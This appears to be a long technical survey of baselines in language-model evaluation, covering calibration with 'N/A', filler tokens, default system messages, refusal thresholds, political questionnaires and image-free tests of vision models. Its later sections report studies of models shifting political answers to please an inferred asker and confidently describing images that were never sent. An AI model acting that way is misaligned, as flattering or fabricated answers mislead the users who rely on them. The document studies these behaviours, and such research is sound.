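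The main experiments set every part of a circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. A repeat of the tests used mean ablation, which replaced each activation with its average at the same word position across altered versions of the task's prompts. *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and type, as a share of the original accuracy. The *specificity gap* is the loss from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits, in percentage points.

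| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusions hold with either replacement. Ablating a task's own component circuit harms the task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit, while neuron circuits are much more specific. Some figures change. The necessity of the RelP neuron circuits in the two Llama models fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36 with mean ablation, and the specificity gap for addition grew in three of the five models.

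The check was particularly important for Llama-3.2-3B, where zeroing a few activations was destructive. Zeroing a component circuit could have made it look unspecific just by breaking the model and hurting every task equally. Replacing those few activations with their means does no such harm, but mean ablation raised the gap for the model's EAP-IG component circuits only from −0.6 to 2.9 points. The gap for its EAP-IG neuron circuits rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points, so zero ablation may have hidden some of their specificity.

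Li and Subramani also report that component circuits are consistent from prompt to prompt and neuron circuits are not. With EAP-IG, parts that appear in the circuits of at least half of a task's prompts make up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's component circuit, but only 3.9% of its neuron circuit. Mean ablation does not test this finding, because they ablated the same circuits both times. Both search methods find circuits by comparing each prompt with an altered one, such as a sentence with the two names swapped, so other alterations might have produced different circuits.

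## Text that is meant to have no content

A researcher who can see only a model's answers can still use a baseline by putting text such as "N/A" where the real input would go. If the model still favours one answer, the researcher can correct for that preference in its later answers.

### Calibration with "N/A"

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed using content-free text as a baseline for GPT-3. They classified text with few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples. A prompt might contain "Subpar acting." labelled as negative and "Beautiful film." labelled as positive, followed by a new review for the model to label. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often or late in the prompt, and towards words that were common in its training data. In a task with 14 equally common categories,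 it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These preferences usually shifted all of a prompt's scores in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the usual cut-off of 50%, but a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the review. With the two examples above, GPT-3 scored it as 61.8% positive. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

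corrected score of label y = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

Suppose a review scores 58% positive and 42% negative. The corrected scores are 58 / 61.8 = 0.94 and 42 / 38.2 = 1.10. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the review about 46% positive, which changes its label to negative. If GPT-3 had scored the string as 50% positive, the review would have stayed at 58% and kept its label. In effect, the correction moves the cut-off for a positive label from 50% to the string's score of 61.8%. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities), the correction is the usual subtraction f(x) − f(x′), here 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16.

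The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, from 43.9% to 73.9%, when the largest GPT-3 model sorted news articles by topic without any examples. It assumes that the string carries no information about the label and that the right answer to an uninformative input is an even split between the labels.

### Strings that carry information after all

Zhao and colleagues tried several strings on two tasks. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

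| String used for the correction | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Every string was better than no correction, but the choice among them was worth up to ten points, and "abc" did well on reviews and worst on news. The best string for reviews was "the man.", which has content for any human reader. That content has no bearing on whether a film is good, which is all the method needs. (In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word.)

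"N/A" has associations of its own. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that the open model GPT-J leaned systematically towards "positive" on sentiment tasks after correction with "N/A". The correction divides by the string's own score, so GPT-J had probably scored "N/A" as too negative. Using a single random English word instead improved overall performance across 24 datasets.

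The problem is worse when the task compares two texts. In one test, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and the content-free version replaces both with "N/A". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Batch Calibration* that models tend to score the identical strings as a match. The correction then removes a preference that comes from those strings rather than from the prompt. The correction cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this test from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above guessing, but raised the accuracy of the larger PaLM 2-L by five points.

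Strings that all seem empty to a person can also differ greatly in how well they fit the rest of a prompt. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) had GPT-4 write many "null-meaning" inputs, then used another model to estimate the probability that the sentence "It is about …" would come next. The probability was 0.9996 after "This is an example sentence.", 0.0267 after "123abc" and 0.0008 after a row of slashes. They kept the strings with high scores. The scores measure how naturally the texts join, not how far a string favours one label, so they don't show that the slashes would make a worse correction.

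### When an even split is the wrong answer

The second premise holds for the film reviews because the test contains equal numbers of each label. It fails when one answer is much more common than the others, as with the rare disease. If 80% of a shop's reviews are positive and a model scores "N/A" as 80% positive, that score matches the true rate, but the correction removes it as a bias. A review scored 75% positive is then classified as negative.

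An even split is also questionable when one label means "can't tell". In many entailment tests, a second sentence either follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. "Neutral" is arguably the correct label for two empty sentences, yet the correction penalises a model for choosing it. On one such test, CB, contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 45.7% to 29.6%, although the matching strings may also explain that drop.

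He et al. adjusted about 0.1% of a model's parameters to make it give all labels similar probabilities on null strings. Training on one batch of 32 strings improved accuracy on real inputs, but further training made the results worse and less stable. They note that too much training could lead the model to give all labels similar probabilities whatever the input.

### Random words and real inputs as replies

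Fei and colleagues argue that the baseline should reflect the subject matter of the task. They tested GPT-J on a set of tweets, about half of them hateful. The model showed no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it put the probability of "hate" at 95% when given random words from the tweets. Their method, domain-context calibration, draws as many random words from the unlabelled texts as an average text contains, and repeats this 20 times. It then divides the model's score for each label by that label's average score on the random samples. A tweet that scores 90% for "hate" would drop to 32% after the two results are rescaled to sum to 100%.

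On three tweet datasets, GPT-3's average macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, was 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with the new method. The method assumes that a jumble of the task's own words is evidence for neither label. But scrambling removes the grammar and leaves the insults, so a high "hate" score for the jumble may be reasonable. Dividing by that score works when the labels are balanced because the jumble then resembles an average tweet, which makes it more a typical baseline than a content-free one.

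Random words can also fail on pairs of texts, since a jumbled question and a jumbled answer may seem related by accident. PaLM 2-S scored 65.6% on the question-answering test with this correction, still below the 81.2% it scored with no correction.

Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced empty inputs with real ones. Their method, batch calibration, averages each label's log-probability over the inputs in the test and subtracts this average from the label's score on each input. With batch calibration, PaLM 2-S reached 82.5% on the question-answering test. Over 13 tasks, it averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration, 65.0% with domain-context calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. About ten unlabelled examples were enough to estimate each label's average.

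This method assumes that the batch contains a balanced mixture of labels. Suppose four reviews have log-odds of 2.0, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2 in favour of "positive". Their average is 1.1, and subtracting it makes the last two negative. This improves the results if those two reviews really are negative, but creates two errors if all four are positive. Each review's label also depends on the other reviews in the batch. Adding a fifth review with log-odds of 6 would raise the average to about 2.1 and turn all four of the original reviews negative.

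### Comparisons from 2026

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared contextual and batch calibration with a method of their own. RBCorr also subtracts average log-probabilities, but takes them from 100 labelled questions with equal numbers of each answer, so the balance is guaranteed. The table gives some of their results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with changes in percentage points:

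| Test | Accuracy without correction | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Entailment (SNLI), three labels | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Social science exam (MMLU), four options | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The content-free baseline did best on the entailment test, so it doesn't always fail on tasks that compare two sentences. On exam questions in four subject areas, it lowered the base model's score by between 9.5 and 14 points, but the version trained to follow instructions lost at most 1.7. In social science, only about 4% of the base model's original answers would have had to change to make the split between A, B, C and D even. Contextual calibration, which is supposed to remove bias toward particular answers, raised that figure to about 39%.

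Bhatt and Ivanova also took RBCorr's correction from one setting and applied it in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Transfers succeeded 10% of the time between models, 10% between prompt formats and 22% between datasets. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's preference once and rely on that figure in other settings.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied an extreme case, in which a model gives almost every input the same label. They tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which produce text by repeatedly filling in masked positions rather than writing from left to right. All five did this with some labels. When the labels were "circle" and "square", they answered "circle" almost every time. This still gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test,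 so it can be mistaken for guessing.

With eight examples in the prompt, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair had collapsed. Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of them, and batch calibration repaired all 45, where "repaired" means that the two labels became roughly balanced. Batch calibration subtracts the average, which almost guarantees this balance, so the count of 45 overstates its success. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45. In the other nine, the scores no longer contained any information about the input, so no correction could recover it.

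The content-free strings showed the direction of the bias but underestimated its size. In the 38 worst cases, they always favoured the label that the model was stuck on. But if the log-odds are 2 for the content-free strings and average 5 for real inputs, subtracting 2 leaves most of the bias in place. Contextual calibration never worked when the preference on these strings was less than 55% of the preference on real inputs. With four labels, it repaired only 49 of 894 collapsed cases, while batch calibration repaired 824. Guo and Yuan still regard batch calibration as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix for deployed models, which may have to answer one input at a time.

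### Scoring answers against a bare "Answer:"

Many multiple-choice tests score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each option, which puts unusual wording at a disadvantage. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". Even a model that can identify the right option may give most of the probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. The option "Puddle" can then score higher than "Whirlpool bath" because it is a more common word.

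Their remedy is to divide by the option's probability after a short prompt that omits the question:

score = p(option | question) / p(option | short prompt)

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the short prompt, while "Puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0001. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 200 for "Whirlpool bath" and 10 for "Puddle", so the method chooses "Whirlpool bath". The short prompt is usually just the end of the real one, such as "because" or "the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues kept this short prompt because the estimates varied wildly when they removed the context entirely.

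The division can raise or lower accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on four tests with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%. In the second column, the model picks the option that is most probable after the short prompt, without the question.

| Test | Question omitted | Plain probability | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
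| ARC-Challenge | 22.6% | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |

The second column may explain these results. In OpenBookQA, the option that sounds most likely without the question is usually wrong, so discounting it helps. In ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, that option is right more often than chance, so the division discards useful information. COPA, a test with two options, is an exception. The short prompt alone gets 56.0%, above the 50% expected by chance, yet the division still raises accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2%.

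The division can also change how models rank on a leaderboard. On RTE, an entailment test, the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scores 55.2% using plain probability, and the one with 13 billion scores 52.7%. After the division, the smaller model scores 48.7% and the larger one 54.9%. Both models are close to guessing on this test, so neither ranking means much.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard for such choices. On three of its ten tests (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA), it divides the probability of each answer given the question by the probability of the same answer after a bare "Answer:". *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows the same rule. Gu and colleagues compared four ways of scoring on 15 models, and this one was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA but for none on ARC-Easy. They chose a method for each test based partly on such results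 and partly on how much computation each method needed, so the standard makes scores comparable but doesn't show that "Answer:" is neutral.

For yes-or-no questions, they advise against any correction, although they concede that dividing would counter a preference for "yes". They argue that a competent model should be able to produce such common words without help. Bhatt and Ivanova favor correcting the scores for these questions, because a preference for one word may hide what a model knows. Both positions are reasonable, since the corrected score is a better measure of knowledge, while the uncorrected score reflects the answer a user would get.

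### Filler tokens in place of reasoning

Many models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning before answering. The improvement could come from the content of the reasoning or from the extra computation that writing any tokens allows. Comparing these answers with immediate ones doesn't separate the two effects, so some researchers replace the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300.

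If filler has no effect, the filler baseline and the direct-answer baseline give the same result. This seemed to be the case for older models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but it left open whether larger models would benefit.

Some later models do benefit from filler. Ryan Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, without written reasoning. Rewording or removing the prompt's explanation of the filler changed the result by less than a point, so the explanation probably didn't cause the gain. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

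According to the safety organisation Redwood Research, filler tokens placed after a problem can help a model solve it. The model can use its activations at those positions to work on the problem, then use the results at the final position. Filler placed before the problem should not help, because the model cannot use later text when it processes an earlier token. This suggests that moving the filler to the front would be a useful control, since it keeps the prompt the same length but prevents the model from using the filler positions to work on the problem.

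Filler tokens can also help smaller models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added between 16 and 8,192 filler tokens to the prompts of open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Some kinds of filler consistently helped, and the smaller models gained more, but the best kind and amount varied by model. *Reading Between the Dots* found that the gains grow as the filler gets longer, then level off and decline when it is very long. Redwood Research saw no significant gain for DeepSeek v3.

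The kind of filler can greatly affect accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters on three artificial tasks. Every kind of filler helped the model count variables, but none helped with arithmetic. Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy on four-digit multiplication by 1.5 points from 90.6%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero.

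Suppose Opus 4.5 scored 90% on the mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning. The reasoning would add 45 points compared with an immediate answer and 39 compared with filler. The first figure includes the effect of extra computation, while the second is closer to the effect of the words themselves. Both comparisons are legitimate, provided that the filler does not itself lower accuracy. If the filler on the multiplication task were a list of fruits, a researcher would credit written reasoning with nearly all of the Qwen model's accuracy, although the model can do most of the problems without it. The same condition applies to filler text used to match the length of an image.

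## Empty prompts and default system messages

The calibration studies replace one part of a longer prompt with an empty string. A researcher can also remove the task itself and see what the model does by default. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, did this with 16 open models from the GPT-OSS, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

They wrote 36 short openings that name no topic, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and strings of punctuation. For each text, a model received one opening at random and continued until it stopped or reached 4,096 tokens. Kwon and Zou collected 16,000 texts per model and had GPT-OSS-120B label their topics. (Two other labelling models gave similar results.)

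The texts covered more than 100 subjects, but the mix differed between model families. Programming accounted for 27.1% of GPT-OSS's texts and mathematics for 24.6%. Llama's topics were far less concentrated, with literature the most common at 9.1%. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek produced religious text in 4.6% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and almost none for GPT-OSS.

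Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the token sequence a chat model takes as input. The template marks where the system and user messages begin and end. Without it, the models received only the opening words, with no sign that a user was waiting for a reply.

### Dispositions or training format

One reading is that these texts reveal the models' dispositions, because a model given no topic has to choose one itself. The results were stable enough to support this reading. When Kwon and Zou split the openings into random halves with the same mix of styles, the topics hardly differed between them. The two sizes of GPT-OSS had almost the same mix of topics, and a simple classifier could identify the model family behind a single text 80.4% of the time.

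The texts may instead reflect the format of the training data. Chat models learn first from ordinary documents and later from formatted conversations. Without a template, "Actually," looks like a fragment of a document, so the model continues it with the kind of text that often followed such fragments in training. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from exam data. One DeepSeek text reproduced a file format for storing chatbot conversations, with a question labelled "human" and an answer labelled "gpt".

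The opening's style also changed the topics. Openings like "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more about mathematics and programming. How often a model wrote about a topic did not necessarily reflect its ability in that area. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, but according to Kwon and Zou it is not necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests.

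Stability and family resemblance don't distinguish the two readings, because models in a family usually share much of their training data. Adding the template is a better test, because if the topic shares were dispositions, some trace of them should appear in a chat as well. When Kwon and Zou put an opening such as "Let's think step by step." into the template, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to think through. The 27.1% figure therefore describes GPT-OSS when it generates unformatted text, and there is no evidence yet that chatting with the model steers people towards programming.

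The template isn't neutral either. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models to "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

### Four kinds of "no system prompt"

Most evaluations keep the template and vary the system message. In a paper, "no system prompt" can mean that the researcher left out the system turn, included an empty one, used the stock sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or kept the message that the developer uses in its own product. With a hosted model, the provider may also add text that the researcher can't see, which is one reason Kwon and Zou used only open models.

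A model may still receive a system message when the user leaves it out. The chat template that Alibaba published with the Qwen2.5 chat models inserts a default system message if the first message isn't a system message. The template for the next generation, Qwen3, does not.

| What the researcher supplies | What Qwen2.5 receives | What Qwen3 receives |
|---|---|---|
| No system message | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | No system turn |
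| An empty system message | An empty system turn | An empty system turn |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | That sentence | That sentence |
| The developer's product message | That message | That message |

If a researcher compares the two models by running the same script without a system message, only Qwen2.5's prompt will therefore include a description of the model. To remove it, the researcher has to supply an empty system message, which produces a system turn that Qwen3's prompt doesn't have by default.

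Some defaults contain instructions. The template for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the same developer, inserted a message that ended with "You should think step-by-step." A test of whether that instruction helps QwQ, with "no system message" as the baseline, would have compared the instruction with itself and probably shown little difference. Llama 3.1's template inserts the model's knowledge cutoff date and a current date, which is harmless for most tests but not for questions about recent events.

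### How many layers a system message changes

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much system messages change a model's internal computation. They ran 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 questions under 20 system messages. At each layer, they compared the activations for a question with those from a baseline run. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 when the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both runs. They counted a layer as changed if its average score fell below 0.95.

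These are the average shares of changed layers for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Category | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | "Respond to the user." | 4.9% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
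| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |

Length doesn't explain the order, since the safety messages were slightly longer on average than the personas. The gap between personas and safety messages also appeared in the largest models, at 81.5% against 9.1% in Llama-3.1-70B and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B.

The baseline is less clear. Usama and Chang call it "no-prompt", but their list of 20 messages includes an empty string as one of the four minimal messages. In one place they count 20 messages plus the baseline, and in another they use only 19 messages, as if the empty string were the baseline. If it was, comparing it with itself added a zero to the average for the minimal messages. The other three would then average about 6.5%, even closer to the 7.3% for safety.

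Usama and Chang used each model's official template but do not discuss whether default system messages affected their baseline. If their script left out the system turn in the baseline run, the six Qwen2.5 models received the sentence about Alibaba Cloud, and SmolLM2 received a similar message introducing it as a helpful assistant. For these seven models, they would then have measured the change from one system message to another, while for most of the rest they measured the change from no message.

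These seven models also have the lowest scores. Averaged over all the messages, the share of changed layers was between 3.6% and 20.1% for the Qwen2.5 models and 4.2% for SmolLM2. The other ten models all scored at least 31.2%. Usama and Chang attribute the differences between families to architecture and training, but different baselines could produce the same split.

Two results give reason to doubt that the baseline explains most of it. Minimal messages, including "You are a helpful assistant.", changed few layers on average, so adding such a sentence to the baseline should not matter much, although the effect varied widely between models. The share also rose with size within the Qwen2.5 family, even though the inserted sentence was the same. Running Qwen2.5 once with its default system message and once with an explicitly empty system turn would settle the question. This test would take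 little compute, since extracting the activations for all 14 smaller models took about an hour on one graphics card.

Usama and Chang conclude that a model processes a safety message but doesn't deeply act on it. Their measure, CKA, can't fully support this because it subtracts each run's average activation across tokens before comparing two runs. If a safety message shifted every token's activation by the same amount in the same direction, the score would still be exactly 1. Usama and Chang cite earlier work that found refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, so a uniform shift could greatly affect refusals. Testing whether safety messages change refusals requires comparing the model's answers with and without them.

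### Separating discrimination from the refusal threshold

A higher refusal rate can mean two different things. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse more readily whatever the request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two with a pair of numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

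c = −½ × ( z(H) + z(F) )

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal threshold is described by c, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

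Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Then d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. The table compares two system messages that both raise its refusal rate on harmful requests to 93%.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| With message A | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| With message B | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

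Message A only lowers the threshold, while message B improves discrimination. An evaluation that used only harmful requests would give the two messages the same score.

### System messages and refusals in 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models. They wrote 72 system messages covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each priority came in three levels of detail, with three wordings of each. Ten open models answered 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every message. Three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

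The priority in the message affected the threshold (c) more than it affected discrimination (d′). Its partial eta squared was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. Partial eta squared is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. On the 28 requests that all 13 models answered, the figures were 0.215 and 0.060, so the uneven samples don't seem to have produced the result.

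The effect on the threshold was moderate but had the same direction in all 13 models. Average c was 0.302 with messages that put refusing first and 0.553 with messages that put answering first. For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, switching from answering-first to refusing-first messages would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. By comparison, average d′ was 2.46 with messages about answering and 2.25 with messages about relying on evidence. At an average threshold, that difference would change the refusal rate by about three percentage points for harmful requests and one for harmless ones.

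More detailed instructions also lowered the average threshold (c), from 0.506 with vague messages to 0.363 with messages that included a rule for uncertain cases. They did not reliably improve discrimination (d′), which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

The differences between models were much larger, with a partial eta squared of 0.914 for d′ and 0.942 for c. Changing the model is therefore likely to improve discrimination more than rewriting the message.

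The d′ figures need careful interpretation because the analysis counts clarifying questions and offers of safe help as non-refusals. A model that recognises a harmful request and asks about the user's purpose is scored as if it had missed the danger. System messages that encourage questions can therefore lower d′ without making the model worse at recognising harm.

Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran every model with no system message, but they left this condition out of the main analysis because it has no level of detail. They report no separate d′ or c for it in their text or tables. The figure of 0.286 therefore measures only how much the messages differ from one another, and a developer can't use it to tell whether adding a typical message makes models refuse more often.

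The researchers omitted the system turn in this condition, but two of the models, Qwen-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B, may have received a system message anyway. Qwen2's standard template inserts "You are a helpful assistant." when no system message is given, and Qwen2.5's inserts a longer version. If the researchers used these templates, the published figure may need correcting.

### Evaluations that vary the message but never remove it

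*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that store facts about a user, such as being vegetarian, and add them to the system message of later conversations. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on tests of whether irrelevant memories distort an answer, and 97% on tests of whether memories make the model agree with the user too readily.

They checked whether the results hold under different system messages. This can show whether the wording around the memories matters, but not what happens without a system message, because the memories are part of it. The median failure rate is also 97%, so a worse message could hardly raise it. Similar results under several assistant-style messages would therefore be weak evidence that such messages are neutral in general, and they would not contradict the changes in refusal that Gupta and Tanwisuth found.

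The system message can also affect the results of ability tests. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), Cheng and Mastropaolo found that system messages could help or hinder code generation, depending on the configuration. Java was significantly more sensitive to them than Python, so a message that makes no difference in a Python test may still affect a Java one.

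### Political questionnaires

Tests of political bias usually give a model a questionnaire and report where its answers fall. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises academic tests of this kind as showing that the answers depend more on the prompt than on the model. How far this is true depends on which prompts the researchers compare.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave seven models a 70-item questionnaire under 12 political personas and a baseline without a persona. The choice among these 13 system messages accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones. Differences between models accounted for less than 3%. The researchers acknowledge that the first two figures are high partly because they wrote the personas to cover the political range. In an earlier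 audit they mention, which held the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

The baseline matters when Bućan and colleagues compare how easily models move left and right. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left), and a model scores 70 without a persona. A radical left persona moves it to 95 and a hardline right persona moves it to 15. The model moved 25 points left and 55 points right, so it seems to follow the right-wing persona more readily. But it ends 5 points from the left extreme and 15 from the right one, which suggests the opposite. Bućan and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about which direction models are easier to steer in.

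A much smaller change than a persona can also affect a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, with no system message, and varied one sentence before the question. The table shows how often a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

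| Sentence before the question | Closer to Democrats, range over six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| The asker is a university researcher who audits AI | Within 5 points of the result without a sentence |
| The asker is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| The asker is a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the prompt without a sentence about the asker already implies a certain kind of asker. When they had the models describe who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In another test, the models had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no sentence about the asker, 87% with the progressive asker and 19% with the conservative one.

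This fits their explanation, but a left-leaning model might also name its own preferred answer as the one the asker wants. A second piece of their evidence is weaker. The models that leaned furthest left at baseline moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign that the models adapt to the user. But movement is measured from the baseline, so the baseline score is part of both quantities. If two models start at −1.3 and −1.0 and both end at +0.5, they move by 1.8 and 1.5. The model that starts further left moves more, even though both give the conservative asker the same answers.

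On 30 of the questions, they also described the asker as a student doing homework, an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a survey. The student description made almost no difference. The other two moved the answers slightly to the right, by about 7% of the shift that the conservative asker caused. The finding that these models lean left by default therefore doesn't depend much on which ordinary, non-partisan asker the researcher chooses, but it is a poor guide to the answers that a user who mentions being a conservative Republican will get.

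## Blank images and missing images in vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. To find out how much of a model's score on a test depends on the images, researchers run the test again without them and compare the two scores. The second run is called a blind control. The wording of the questions complicates this check, because a question about a picture implies that there is one.

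There are at least four ways to run a baseline with a blank or missing image, and they give the model different information. Suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the picture?"

| What the researcher does | What the model receives | A sensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the image and says nothing | Text that implies a picture | "I don't see a picture." |
| Removes the image and says so | Text stating that there is no picture | A guess, if the prompt asks for one |
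| Sends a black, white or grey image | A picture with nothing in it | "No." |
| Sends an unrelated photograph | A picture of something else | "No", unless it happens to show a dog |

Most vision-language models convert an image into tokens and process them together with the text tokens. In the models that Zhang and colleagues used to study refusals, the image input took up between 194 and 4,160 tokens. A blank image takes up as many tokens as a photograph of the same size. It also gives the model evidence that the picture doesn't contain a dog, for example, whereas removing the image leaves the model with no evidence about whether there is one.

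### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions across 20 categories and sent them to models without any image or system message. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They call it a mirage when a model answers as though it had an image and expresses no doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average.

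Some answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depended on the wording around the question. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The instruction sounds like a request for caution, but it also implies that there is visual evidence. Adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one had a similar effect. Models detected the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but this line largely removed the difference. Tests that don't mention the missing image can therefore differ in how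 strongly the remaining text implies that one is present.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that listed one attachment but no image attached. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent care. The images it imagined were therefore not typical, and using its answers as a neutral baseline would skew that baseline toward disease.

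### The mirage score

To measure how far models can get on a benchmark without its images, Asadi and colleagues define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

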